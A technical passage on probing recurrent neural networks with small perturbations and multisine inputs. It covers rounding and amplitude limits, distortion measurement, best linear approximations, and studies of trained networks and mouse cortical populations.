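Sampled tokens do not change smoothly with the perturbation ε. Suppose a network chooses token "a" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below a probability p, where p is 0.5 at the baseline and rises by 0.25 per unit of ε. If two runs with perturbations of +0.1 and −0.1 share a seed, they choose different tokens only when the random number falls between 0.475 and 0.525, which happens in 5% of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.011, compared with 0.035 for independent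 seeds. With a shared seed, the standard error still grows as the perturbation shrinks, but as 1/√ε instead of 1/ε.

If the experimenter can read p, recording it instead of the token removes the sampling noise at that step. Sampling noise is harder to remove when the network reads its tokens back as input, because a single different token changes everything after it. Feeding the baseline run's tokens to the perturbed run keeps the two comparable, but the measured response then leaves out any effect that passes through the choice of token.

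A shared seed helps only if both runs use their random numbers in the same order. Comparing two baseline runs with the same seed is a useful first check, because any difference between them adds to the noise floor. On a GPU, the order of additions can depend on the batch size, which may change the last digit of the result.

### Errors from a finite random signal

A random probing signal can cause errors that look like sampling noise even in a deterministic network. Suppose the experimenter sends a random sequence of +a and −a to the linearised four-unit network for 1,000 steps and estimates each Markov parameter from the average product of the output and the delayed input. In a finite sequence, delayed copies of the input are correlated by chance, so each estimate includes small contributions from the other parameters. The standard error for the largest parameter, 0.302, is about 0.026, or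 8%.

Increasing the amplitude doesn't reduce the error from overlaps, because it scales the unwanted contributions by the same factor as the wanted one. A longer signal reduces this error, and so does least squares, which takes the overlaps into account. A larger amplitude also doesn't improve the relative accuracy of the Gramian P when it is estimated from the covariance of states under white noise. With 1,000 independent Gaussian samples, the standard error of each estimated variance is 4.5% of the true variance.

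Doubling the amplitude helps identify the source of an error. The relative error from sampled outputs halves, the error from a finite random signal stays the same, and the error from curvature quadruples if f‴ causes it. Repeating a run with the same probing signal reveals only the noise from sampled outputs, so the experimenter has to draw a new signal to see the finite-signal error.

### One amplitude for many directions

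So far ε has had to suit only one direction. Suppose that a disturbance of size ε produces a response of size s₁ε in the most sensitive direction and sᵣε in the least sensitive one that the experimenter wants to find. Let L be the linear range, measured as the largest acceptable response. The strongest response must satisfy s₁ε ≤ L and the weakest must satisfy sᵣε ≥ η. A single amplitude can do both only if

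s₁/sᵣ ≤ L/η.

With L = 0.1, which limits the error to about 0.3% for a tanh unit at zero, this ratio is about 1.7 million in 32-bit arithmetic, 205 in fp16 and 26 in bfloat16. At these limits, the weakest direction is barely detectable because its response is no larger than the rounding error. Measuring it to within 10% requires a ratio ten times smaller, which is only 2.6 in bfloat16.

The reachable directions of the four-unit network already exceed this. Reaching the hardest direction takes 144 times as much input energy as reaching the easiest, so their gains differ by a factor of 12. In a bfloat16 network with the same gains and activations of order one, an amplitude that brought the strongest response to 0.1 would leave the weakest at 0.008, about twice the rounding error.

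The remedy is to scale each direction separately:

1. Make a pilot experiment with one cautious amplitude and estimate the gain sᵢ in each direction.
2. Repeat the experiment with amplitude εᵢ = L/sᵢ, so that every direction produces a response near the top of the linear range.
3. Divide each response by its own εᵢ.
4. If the larger disturbances reveal new weak directions, repeat from step 2.

Every direction then has a relative rounding error of about η/L, which is 4% in bfloat16. Himpe's emgr software allows this for single units and channels by accepting either a separate maximum scale for each input and each state variable or a complete matrix of scales.

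It can also repeat the experiment at four fractions of the maximum scale, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and average the results. Averaging is risky with coarse rounding because the Gramian formula divides each product by the square of the scale. In bfloat16, rounding alone can make a run at 0.001 contribute 15 per step, when a unit with gain one should contribute 1. An experimenter who wants to compare amplitudes should keep a separate Gramian for each.

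Rescaling the recordings afterwards is no substitute for choosing a suitable amplitude. A later version of emgr, which Himpe described in 2022, can divide each unit's response by its largest absolute value, so that every response lies between −1 and 1. This helps when units have different natural scales, but it can't restore a response that rounding has destroyed, and it makes a unit whose response is only rounding error as prominent as the others.

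A larger perturbation can't always make a weak response measurable. Raising h2 by 0.48 while lowering h4 by 0.88 changes the output of the four-unit network by less than 0.009 over three steps. An output change of 0.1 would require a perturbation eleven times as large, far outside the range of a tanh unit. Every unit the perturbation passes through must also stay within its linear range, including units the experimenter doesn't record. Only a longer recording or a more precise number format would give a clearer result in this case.

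### Growth and decay over time

Even an amplitude that suits the first few steps may not suit later ones. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a small perturbation grows over a long run. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, define it as the limit, for large T, of

(1/T) log ‖A(T) ⋯ A(2)A(1)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. A perturbation of size ε grows roughly to εe^(λT) after T steps. If λ is positive, it leaves the linear range after about

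T = ln(L/ε)/λ

steps. Starting with a smaller ε extends this horizon, but only logarithmically, and ε can't go below the noise floor. With L = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the longest possible horizon is 143 steps in 32-bit arithmetic and 32 steps in bfloat16.

A usable measurement has a shorter horizon. Rounding errors from the first steps grow at the same rate as the perturbation, so the ratio between them doesn't improve with time. To keep a single early rounding error below 10% of the response, the experimenter has to start with a perturbation ten times the noise floor. The horizon is then 120 steps in 32-bit arithmetic and 9 in bfloat16. Rounding errors from several early steps add up, so the real horizons are somewhat shorter.

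If λ is negative, the response eventually falls below the noise floor. For example, a mode that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step has λ ≈ −0.105. If its response starts at 0.1, it falls below the rounding error of a value near one after about 136 steps in 32-bit arithmetic and 31 in bfloat16.

Differences between growth rates also limit how long a single amplitude works. In the four-unit network, the ratio between the modes with decay rates 0.9 and 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, so one amplitude works for both for only 24 steps in 32-bit arithmetic and 5 in bfloat16. As the experiment gets longer, the slowest-decaying or fastest-growing mode makes up more of the recorded state.

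An experimenter who can set the hidden state can avoid these limits by dividing a long run into short segments. In each segment, they start again from the baseline state, apply new displacements of a suitable size, and measure the matrix that maps the starting state to the ending state. Multiplying these matrices gives the response over the whole run. The multiplication should use a more precise number format than the network does, or the weak directions will disappear again.

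The exponent λ is an average, so a perturbation can grow a great deal before it decays. For example, if one unit feeds another with a weight of 50 and both have a decay rate of 0.5, λ is negative, yet displacing the first unit produces a response fifty times as large in the second unit one step later. The experimenter therefore needs to look for the largest response at any step.

Halloran and colleagues prove that λ is never positive in a Mamba block. The block's state matrices are diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so no step can amplify a perturbation to its state. They conclude that small errors from 16-bit arithmetic don't grow exponentially within the block, and their measurements on Mamba language models broadly agree. The theorem doesn't cover a model that samples tokens and takes them back as input, where a small perturbation can change a token.

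### The amplitude sweep

The formulas give a starting amplitude, but the only way to be sure it is suitable is to try others. In an amplitude sweep, the experimenter halves and doubles ε several times, repeats the experiment at each value, and divides each response by its ε. The results scatter or drop to zero when ε is too small, and drift steadily when it is too large. There should be a plateau in between, where the results barely change.

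All three occur in a version of the four-unit network that rounds its stored hidden state to the nearest 0.01. The table gives the output two steps after an input pulse, divided by the size of the pulse. The correct value is 0.2, the ratio for an infinitesimal pulse in the unrounded network.

| Pulse size | Rounded network | Unrounded network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
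| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| 0.8 | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| 1.6 | 0.113 | 0.114 |

The rounded network's apparently perfect plateau from 0.05 to 0.4 is partly luck. Pulses of 0.06 and 0.08 give 0.167 and 0.25, and at 0.4 the rounding error happens to cancel a curvature error of 5%. Repeated doubling can easily land on such favourable values, so it helps to include a few sizes in between.

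When curvature dominates, the sweep also shows how large the error is. The error of a two-sided estimate quadruples when ε doubles, so the difference between the estimates at 2ε and ε is three times the error at ε. If they differ by 3%, the estimate at ε is wrong by about 1%. Subtracting a third of the difference from the estimate at ε removes most of this error and gives the same result as the four-run formula.

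A response can be proportional to the size of a pulse and still be nonlinear. A rectified linear unit passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so it has no derivative at zero. Starting there, its response to a positive pulse is proportional to the pulse at every size, but its response to a negative pulse is zero. A gate that multiplies two signals, both zero at the baseline, doesn't respond when only one changes, but does when both change together.

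The experimenter therefore has to test additivity too. They disturb the network in one direction, then another, then both at once, and check that the third response is the sum of the first two. This test detects the corner if the two disturbances are opposite, and the gate if they are applied to different channels. For a tanh unit at zero that receives two equal disturbances of size ε, the relative discrepancy is about ε², or 1% when ε is 0.1. This is three times the relative error from either disturbance alone, so additivity is also the more sensitive test. In a large network the experimenter can't test every pair of directions, but a few random combinations of many directions will reveal most strong interactions. A multisine can test for nonlinearity at many frequencies in one run.

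The plateau is usually narrower for weak directions and late steps, so the sweep should include the weakest direction the experimenter intends to keep and the last step they intend to use. If there is no plateau, no amplitude gives a reliable linear response in that number format. The experimenter can then use a more precise format, shorten the recording or drop the direction from the estimated subspace.

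People who plan to steer a network have less freedom to choose the size, but they still benefit from a sweep that extends to the size they need. If that size lies on the plateau, they can rely on the linearised subspaces to predict the intervention's effect. If it lies above the plateau, as a pulse of 0.8 does in the four-unit network, they need to measure the response at that size.

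## Measuring nonlinear distortion with multisines

Experimenters use an amplitude sweep to find perturbations small enough for the response to be linear. With a suitable multisine, they can also measure how nonlinear the response is at the amplitude they want to use. Once the transient has died out, a linear system with constant A, B and C responds to a sine wave only at that wave's frequency, so output at any frequency missing from the input must come from nonlinearity or noise.

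### How u³ creates new frequencies

Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, start with a cosine that passes through y = u³. A cosine contains the frequencies ω and −ω, because 2cos(ωt) = e^{iωt} + e^{−iωt}. Cubing it multiplies three such sums, and each product adds three frequencies, every one of them ω or −ω. The possible totals are ±ω and ±3ω:

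(2cos ωt)³ = 6cos ωt + 2cos 3ωt.

When the input is a sum of several sine waves, a polynomial term of degree d produces output at every sum of d frequencies chosen from the input's frequencies and their negatives, with repeats allowed. The same rule applies to any static nonlinearity that a polynomial can approximate. It also applies to many systems with memory through the Volterra series, which generalises the impulse response to products of past inputs.

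Engineers call the frequencies of a periodic signal its lines, and line k completes k cycles per period. If the input contains only odd lines, terms of even degree produce only even lines, because an even number of odd numbers has an even sum. Terms of odd degree produce only odd lines. In a network that runs in discrete steps, with N steps per period, a line k above N/2 reappears at N − k, so N must be even to keep odd and even lines separate.

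### Detection lines

An odd multisine excites only odd frequency lines, so even distortion appears at the even lines. Odd distortion is harder to detect because much of it falls on the excited lines, on top of the linear response, so the experimenter leaves some odd lines unexcited too. In *A nonlinear state-space approach to hysteresis identification*, Noël, Esfahani and colleagues (2016) divide the odd lines into groups of three and drop one from each group at random. The unexcited lines, both odd and even, are called detection lines.

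Suppose a unit computes u − u³/3, the beginning of the Taylor series of tanh, and the input consists of lines 1, 3 and 7 with amplitude 0.2 each. Line 5 is empty in the input, but the cubic term fills it in four ways:

Suppose a multisine excites harmonics 1, 3 and 7 of its base frequency but not harmonic 5. In steady state, a linear time-invariant network would not respond at harmonic 5. A cubic nonlinearity can produce a response there by combining three excited harmonics, with repeats allowed: 5 = 1 + 1 + 3 = 3 + 3 − 1 = 7 − 1 − 1 = 7 + 1 − 3. Output at harmonic 5 above the noise level therefore indicates odd-order distortion.

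Across random phases, the output at line 5 has a typical amplitude of 0.0053, or 2.6% of the amplitude of each input wave. Doubling the input raises this ratio to about 11%.

Choosing the empty lines at random makes the distortion level at those lines a fair estimate of the level at their excited neighbours. If the experimenter instead excited every fourth line (1, 5, 9 and so on), most sums of three frequencies would fall on excited lines. In the middle of the band, the empty odd lines would then receive only about a quarter of the distortion power that the excited lines receive from u³, and the network would look more linear than it is.

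Whether the distortion is odd or even also gives a clue to its cause. When the four-unit network starts from rest with zero baseline input, reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output, so its even lines stay empty at every amplitude. A baseline input of 1 moves the tanh units to a curved part of their range, which produces even distortion. A gate that multiplies two signals can also produce it. Noël and colleagues tested a simulated vibrating system with hysteresis, in which the restoring force depends on the history of the motion. They found only odd distortion at all four input levels, so they could restrict their nonlinear model to odd terms.

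In a physical experiment, the actuator may disturb the detection lines, which should be empty in the input. A simulated network receives exactly the designed input unless coarse rounding changes it. In bfloat16, the spectrum of the stored input is worth computing before attributing output at the detection lines to the network's nonlinearity.

### Separating distortion from noise

Noise also appears at the detection lines. To measure it, the experimenter repeats the same multisine for several periods. In the steady state, the distortion is the same in every period but the noise varies, so the variance between periods measures only the noise.

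To measure the distortion, the experimenter draws new random phases and keeps the amplitudes. In the example above, the cubic term contributes to line 3 through 3 + 1 − 1, whose phase always equals that of the input at line 3 because the phase of line 1 cancels. This contribution is a constant change in the gain, which averaging cannot remove. The cubic term also contributes through 1 + 1 + 1, whose phase is three times that of line 1, so this contribution scatters from draw to draw like noise.

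Pintelon, Schoukens and Lataire (2020), in *Best Linear Approximation of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems Subject to Process Noise*, describe two procedures based on this. The robust method records P periods for each of M phase draws. If the noise in one period has variance σₙ² and the scattered distortion has variance σₛ², the averages over P periods vary between draws with variance

σₛ² + σₙ²/P.

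In the robust method, the experimenter estimates the noise variance σₙ² from the variation between periods, then subtracts σₙ²/P from the variance across draws to get the distortion variance σₛ². This method doesn't need detection lines, which are frequencies left out of the input, but it can't distinguish odd from even distortion. The fast method needs only one draw, because it compares the level at the detection lines with the variance between periods.

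Schoukens and colleagues recommend two periods per draw and as many draws as time allows when nothing is known in advance, but only one period per draw when distortion dominates. The second case applies to a deterministic network, although recording an extra period in the first run is an easy way to check that the transient has gone.

An odd multisine also keeps even distortion out of the measured frequency response. In an experiment on a hair dryer with strong even distortion, the odd multisine gave a standard deviation almost ten times smaller than random noise did in the same measurement time. Matching that accuracy with random noise would have taken about a hundred times as long.

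Noise inside the system can hide a nonlinearity from both methods. Pintelon and colleagues simulate

y(t) = u(t−1) + u(t−2)w(t)²,

where w is random noise. The input multiplies the noise, yet the variance between draws is no larger than the noise variance, so the system passes as linear. A second experiment at a different input power exposes it. If the noise were independent of the input, its contribution to the variance of the estimated gain would fall in inverse proportion to the input power, and here it doesn't fall at all. Dropout multiplies signals by random numbers in a similar way, so a network with dropout switched on calls for at least two input levels.

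### The best linear approximation

The average response over many phase draws is itself a linear model. For a class of inputs with a fixed power spectrum and amplitude distribution, the best linear approximation is the linear system G that minimises the mean-square error

E|y(t) − (Gu)(t)|²,

after the experimenter has removed the means of input and output. The amplitude distribution describes how often the signal takes each value. In many applications, a random-phase multisine with more than ten lines is close enough to Gaussian.

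For a system without memory, G is a single slope, E[yu]/E[u²]. Take y = u − u³/3 and a Gaussian input with mean zero and variance s². Its fourth moment is 3s⁴, so

slope = (s² − 3s⁴/3)/s² = 1 − s².

At s = 0.3, the slope of the linear fit is 0.91, although the derivative at zero is 1. The residual has a standard deviation of 0.82s³, or 0.022, which is 8% of that of the linear part.

For the full tanh function, *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) uses the fact that under Gaussian input this slope equals the average derivative of tanh over the inputs. This average is about 1 − s² + 2s⁴ for small s. Its exact value at s = 0.3 is 0.923, so the cubic formula slightly overestimates the loss of gain.

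The best linear approximation exists even where the derivative does not exist or is useless. For a rectified linear unit under a symmetric, zero-mean input, the best slope is ½. For rounding to the nearest 0.01 under a Gaussian input with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is almost exactly one. Pintelon and colleagues allow such hard nonlinearities, including clipping and quantisers.

Noël and colleagues get subspaces from the measured response by fitting A, B and C to it with a frequency-domain subspace method. The result depends on where the nonlinearity is. Schoukens and colleagues show that when it lies between two linear systems and the input is Gaussian, the best linear approximation is the product of the two linear responses and a constant, so the decay rates stay the same. In a recurrent network the nonlinearity is inside the loop, so the decay rates change too. For example, if a single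 unit h′ = tanh(0.9h + u) is driven so that its pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.3, replacing the tanh by its average slope gives a decay rate of roughly 0.83 instead of 0.9. A disturbance would then shrink to a tenth of its size in about 12 steps instead of 22.

### The amplitude distribution

A nonlinear system can have different best linear approximations for inputs of equal power. Schoukens and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a straight line to the arctangent function. A sine wave is near its extremes much of the time, so the line fits well there and poorly near zero. A Gaussian input is mostly near zero, so the line fits best there.

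The same calculation for u − u³/3 gives the slopes below. The Gaussian signal in the last column has a standard deviation of 0.3, so 0.9 is three standard deviations.

| Input | Slope at root-mean-square value 0.3 | Slope at peak 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| binary sequence | 0.970 | 0.730 |
| sine wave | 0.955 | 0.798 |
| uniform noise | 0.946 | 0.838 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.910 | 0.910 |

The ranking of the signals by gain loss reverses between the columns. The Gaussian signal loses the most gain at equal power, where it reaches the largest values, and the least at equal peak, where it stays closest to zero.

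A multisine with a low crest factor is an advantage in linear measurements but can give misleading results here. Optimising the phases for a low peak makes the amplitude distribution resemble that of a sine wave, so the measured slope no longer applies to Gaussian signals of the same power. A binary sequence is worse. If u is always +s or −s, then u³ equals s²u, and the output of u − u³/3 is exactly proportional to the input. The detection lines would be empty and the unit would appear perfectly linear.

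Non-Gaussian signals can even produce memory that the system lacks. Schoukens and colleagues pass uniform noise e through the filter u(t) = e(t) + 0.5e(t−1) and then through u³. The cubic function has no memory, yet its best linear approximation varies with frequency. Working it out gives a response proportional to

constant + (1 + 0.125z⁻¹)/(1 + 0.5z⁻¹),

where z⁻¹ stands for a delay of one step. A subspace method would report one state with eigenvalue −0.5, which comes entirely from the filter that shaped the input. With Gaussian noise the frequency dependence disappears. Long filters also remove most of it, because a sum of many independent inputs is nearly Gaussian, and for that reason well-chosen binary sequences are often acceptable in practice. A slow hidden unit is itself such a filter. A unit that responds mainly to the latest input is not.

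### The Duffing experiment

Schoukens and colleagues tested how well a linear model could describe an electronic circuit that imitates a forced Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They drove the circuit with random noise up to 200 Hz, split the recording into ten records of 8,692 points, and fitted a two-pole linear model and a noise model to each.

The linear model reproduced the output reasonably well, and the noise model captured the spectrum of the remaining error, which was mostly distortion.

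Schoukens and colleagues compared the theoretical standard deviation with the actual spread of the ten estimates, and report that the theory underestimated the spread by 50% or more. They also give the gap as 4 dB, which means the actual spread was about 1.6 times the predicted one.

Linear theory underestimates the variance of a fitted slope because it assumes that the error is independent of the input. Distortion is uncorrelated with the input but depends on it, and it is largest when the input is large, which is also when a sample most influences the slope. For y = uⁿ under white Gaussian input, the true variance of the slope is 2n + 1 times the predicted one. That factor is seven for u³, and also for u − u³/3, since adding a linear term doesn't change the residual. The error bars are then 2.6 times too narrow. This problem affects models with a few fitted parameters, but not the frequency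 response measured line by line. Fitting each phase draw separately and reporting the spread of the estimates avoids relying on the formula.

The third result shows that a linear model can fail when extrapolated to larger inputs. Schoukens and colleagues applied an input that grew slowly until it exceeded the level used for fitting. The linear model did well at small amplitudes, but its error became very large once the input passed that level.

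They then measured the same circuit with odd multisines, using a period of 4,096 samples and leaving out one odd line in five. At the lowest amplitude, the distortion was 30 dB below the linear response, or about 3% of it. At the highest, it was as large as the linear response. The resonance moved to higher frequencies as the amplitude grew. Averaging over 50 phase draws smoothed the curves but didn't remove the shift, because the shift is part of the best linear approximation at that amplitude.

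### Derivative or average behaviour?

The small-signal linearisation describes infinitesimal interventions at one point and doesn't depend on the probing signal. The best linear approximation describes average behaviour at the perturbation size used, but the experimenter has to measure it again whenever the power, spectrum, amplitude distribution or baseline changes.

For mildly nonlinear systems, the difference from the small-signal gain may be negligible. In *Distortion Contribution Analysis with the Best Linear Approximation*, Cooman, Bronders and colleagues (2016) simulated an amplifier with a root-mean-square input of 50 mV and found a gain only 0.1 dB, or about 1%, below the small-signal value. Seven phase draws were enough for this amplifier, but Cooman and colleagues warn that strongly nonlinear circuits can take several hundred.

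The derivative can predict the effect of a single intervention better than the best linear approximation does. For u − u³/3 with s = 0.3, the derivative is more accurate for every input smaller than about 0.37 in magnitude, which includes 78% of the samples. The best linear approximation still has the lower mean-square error because the remaining large inputs cause most of the error. The derivative is therefore the better choice for one small displacement, while the best linear approximation is more suitable for random disturbances of a known size.

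A trained network may be too nonlinear for either a linearisation around a fixed point or a best linear approximation. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) compares single steps of a trained LSTM with the linearisation at the nearest fixed point and finds an error of around 10%. Over many steps, the errors accumulate and the trajectories diverge. A best linear approximation would have the smallest average error of any single linear model for the chosen inputs, but it would still merge the behaviour around different fixed points into one model.

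The distortion also depends on which frequency lines carry the power. *Multisine electrochemical impedance spectroscopy for Li-ion battery characterisation* (2026) notes that a battery is typically closest to being nonlinear at low frequencies. The same is likely in a network with slow modes, since a slow input accumulates in the state. In a mode with decay rate 0.9, a constant input moves the state by ten times the input's size, while an input that alternates in sign at every step moves it by only about half the input's size. Reducing the amplitude of the lowest lines can therefore remove much of the distortion without weakening the other lines, although the resulting best linear approximation is specific to that spectrum.

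### Chaos, short contexts and moving baselines

The method assumes that a periodic input eventually produces an output with the same period. *Inference and Learning of Nonlinear LFR State-Space Models* (2025) still makes this assumption for its nonlinear models. The assumption excludes chaotic networks and networks that respond at subharmonics, for example with an output that repeats only every second input period. A network with several stable states is also a risk, because different phase draws may leave it in different states. In a deterministic network, these failures are easy to detect. If successive periods still differ by more than rounding after a long run-in, the difference isn't noise, so the experimenter shouldn't subtract it.

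A stronger input can make a chaotic network periodic. In the simulations of *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009), a weak sine wave produced peaks at its own frequency and its harmonics on top of a continuous chaotic spectrum, and a stronger one left only the peaks. *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009) finds that the amplitude required is lowest at an intermediate frequency. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) finds that an input common to all units needs a larger amplitude than independent inputs do. If too few units receive input, even a very strong signal fails to suppress chaos, according to *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023). But forcing a chaotic network into a periodic response changes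 the behaviour that the experimenter set out to study, so the resulting linear model describes the driven network and may have little to do with the network's spontaneous activity.

Short contexts limit the number of lines that can be excited. Suppose a network can process 1,000 steps and its slowest mode has a decay rate of 0.99. Waiting for the transient to decay takes nearly 690 steps, which leaves room for one period of about 310. That period has 78 odd lines, and dropping a third of them leaves 52 to excite. Pintelon and colleagues mention methods that shorten the wait by estimating the transient as a smooth function of frequency, but neighbouring lines must be close enough together for the smoothness to help.

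A moving baseline is a more basic obstacle, because a changing A(t) also creates new frequencies. For example, when the gated unit's decay rate alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, its response to line k includes line k + N/2, even for an infinitesimal input. If N/2 is odd, this puts power on the even detection lines, where it looks like even distortion. Halving the probing signal distinguishes the two, because the response caused by the changing gate also halves, while quadratic distortion falls to a quarter and cubic distortion to an eighth.

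If the baseline is periodic, the experimenter can add a small multisine to measure the linearisation along it. *Kernel-Based Sparse Additive Nonlinear Model Structure Detection through a Linearization Approach* (2025) does this in simulation, driving a nonlinear system with a large sine wave and adding a multisine with a root-mean-square value of 0.001. For batteries that change while they charge, *Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy beyond linearity and stationarity* (Hallemans, Howey and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to estimate a time-varying response and remove slow drift from the recordings.

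When a recurrent network processes text, its baseline is not periodic and generally does not change slowly. The experimenter can still separate odd from even distortion by repeating the same baseline with a random perturbation and then with its negative. Half the sum of the two perturbation responses isolates the even terms, and half the difference removes them, as in a two-sided derivative estimate. Regressing the half-difference on Gaussian perturbations across many runs, separately at each step, gives a best linear approximation for that step. If the network is deterministic and there are many more runs than unknowns, the regression residual consists of odd distortion, rounding error and the effect of any inputs left out of the regression.

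## Experiments on trained networks and neural populations

Engineers usually choose their probing signals, while researchers who study trained networks often use the task's own inputs or compute derivatives instead. In the experiments below, researchers chose perturbations most deliberately when studying living neurons.

### Choosing which neurons to stimulate

A laser can activate selected neurons in a living brain while a microscope records the activity of hundreds of others. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose which neurons to stimulate. Its four datasets come from mouse motor cortex. Each recording covered 500 to 700 neurons and lasted about 25 minutes, with 2,000 trials. In each trial the laser stimulated a group of 10 to 20 neurons for 150 ms, and the microscope recorded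 the response for another 600 ms. The experimenters had picked 100 groups at random, so each group received about 20 trials.

The regression estimates a matrix H that maps a stimulus, with one entry per neuron, to each neuron's total response over time. For a linear system in which every unit receives input and is recorded, H is the sum of the Markov parameters. Summing over time simplifies the regression, but a positive response followed by an equal negative one cancels out in H.

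If H has rank r, its r leading right singular vectors span all the stimulus patterns that have any effect. The algorithm looks for these patterns in rounds, each twice as long as the one before:

1. Estimate H from the trials so far, with a constraint that favours a low rank.
2. Compute one set of stimuli that concentrates on the r leading patterns and another that covers all directions evenly.
3. Draw half of the next round's stimuli from each set, then return to step 1.

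The even split departs from the theory, whose error formula for d neurons gives the concentrated stimuli a weight of d − r and the even coverage a weight of only r. For 663 neurons and rank 15, these weights are 648 and 15. But an early estimate of H may point to the wrong patterns, and Wagenmaker and colleagues found that equal shares worked best. Wagenmaker and Jamieson's algorithm for linear systems also reserves half of its power for random noise.

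They first tested the algorithm on simulators, which were linear models fitted to the four recordings. Each neuron's stimulus could range from 0 to 1, and the stimuli in each trial could total at most 30. In 10,000 simulated trials, the algorithm needed 1.5 to 2 times fewer trials than random or uniform stimulation to reach the same error on three of the four datasets. This test favours the algorithm because the simulators have the low-rank coupling between neurons that it assumes.

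The other test reordered real trials. Wagenmaker and colleagues set aside 20 of the 100 groups for testing and let the algorithm choose each next trial from the other 80. It needed as few as half as many trials as random ordering, and in the worst case it did equally well. They consider this a lower limit on what a live experiment could save, because the algorithm could choose only from groups already picked at random. They leave the live experiment to future work.

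Every stimulus in the recordings was a 150 ms pulse, so these results concern where to inject a disturbance, not its waveform. Where to inject may well matter more than the waveform for a trained network with hundreds of input channels.

### Recovering input effects from a partial recording

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *InputDSA*, compare two driven systems by comparing their controllability matrices. They fit A and B to a recording of each system, then look for the rotation R that minimises

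Σᵢ ‖R A₁ⁱB₁ − A₂ⁱB₂‖²,

where the subscripts refer to the two systems. A small minimum means that an input moves both states in the same way, apart from a rotation. They also compare the A matrices and the B matrices separately.

The simplest way to fit A and B is to regress the next recorded state on the current state and input, which is called dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc). It fails when the recording leaves out part of the state. Suppose an experimenter drives the linearised four-unit network with white noise and records only h1. The input takes two steps to reach h1, so the current input does not help predict the next value. The regression gives a B of zero and a decay rate of about 0.97, although the true system has decay rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and responds to its input. Adding past values of h1 to the regression improves the estimated decay rates, but the estimate of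 B is still zero unless past inputs are included too.

Huang and colleagues therefore replace the regression with a subspace method, N4SID or a variant of MOESP. They tested it on simulated random nonlinear systems with 20 states, recording two of the states with added noise. The input was low-pass filtered white noise, and each run lasted 5,000 steps. Two choices of A and two of B gave four systems, and they ran each with four different inputs. A good method should group the 16 runs by their A matrices when it compares state dynamics and by their B matrices when it compares input effects.

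They measured the grouping with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and near zero for overlapping ones. The table gives the scores for one set of random matrices.

| Method | State dynamics | Input effects |
|---|---|---|
| regression that ignores the input | 0.60 | none estimated |
| regression with the input (DMDc) | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| subspace method | 0.94 | 0.83 |

At a score of 0.94, distances within a group are about 6% of those to the other group, while at 0.19 they are about 81%. The subspace method also separated the groups best on average over 100 sets of matrices. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of states to as many as 1,000 but still recorded only two, the scores for state dynamics declined gradually, while those for input effects did not fall much.

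This is good evidence that the subspace step helps tell systems apart, but it doesn't show that the estimated subspaces are accurate. No method could recover 1,000 state directions from two noisy outputs in 5,000 steps. Grouping systems is easier, because two estimates with the same error still look alike.

Huang and colleagues gave all the inputs the same spectrum and did not compare low-pass noise with white noise. By Chiuso and Picci's analysis, white noise should make the estimation better conditioned. The common spectrum probably helped the comparison of the estimated systems. That comparison corrects only for rotations, but subspace methods recover the state only up to an arbitrary change of basis. If the inputs had different spectra, N4SID might estimate the same system in bases that differ by more than a rotation.

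The amplitude of the input also matters, but the main text doesn't report it. The input enters these systems as u + tanh(u), whose slope is 2 for small inputs and approaches 1 for large ones, so the fitted B can differ by up to a factor of two depending on the size of the input. This isn't a problem when every system receives inputs of the same size, but two identical networks could look different if their inputs differ in size.

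Huang and colleagues also tested how errors in the recorded input affect the distances. They corrupted the record in ten ways, including smoothing and added noise, and the resulting distances still tended to correlate above 0.75 with the originals when the error was as large as the signal. In recurrent networks trained on a reaching task, the distances between state dynamics still correlated strongly with the originals when they replaced the recorded inputs with unrelated random numbers. This helps neuroscientists, who seldom know the true input, but it also means that a plausible comparison of state dynamics is not evidence that the experimenter recorded the right input. The comparison of input effects depended more on the quality of the substitute.

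### Inputs that depend on the network's own actions

Huang and colleagues then applied the method to 15 recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning as artificial flies, which try to find the source of an odour by sensing the wind direction and odour concentration at their own position. They compared the five best networks, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of 200 trials, with five that never succeeded. The input effects were significantly more alike among the best networks, while the state dynamics did not differ significantly between the groups. The singular values of B also fell more slowly in the best networks, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the input excites more dimensions of the hidden state.

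Nobody designed these inputs, and the two groups received different ones. An agent that follows the plume keeps meeting odour, while one that wanders off may smell almost nothing. A recording with little odour contains little information about its effect, so a small singular value of B could reflect a poor input instead of an unresponsive network. Huang and colleagues warn that the method underestimates the state's modes when the input isn't persistently exciting. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by feeding the same input sequence to all ten networks and ignoring their actions.

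Their recordings from rats come closer to this, because the animal's behaviour did not determine the input. The rats heard sound pulses from the left and right and had to turn towards the side with more pulses. Huang and colleagues used the pulse counts in 50 ms bins as the input and compared the neural activity before and after the moment when a rat seemed to commit to a choice. After that moment, the input had less effect and the activity's own dynamics lasted longer. However, they had smoothed the activity with a kernel 250 ms (five bins) wide and reduced it to three dimensions. The smoothing alone makes every response last several bins, so the difference between the two periods is more trustworthy than the decay rates themselves.

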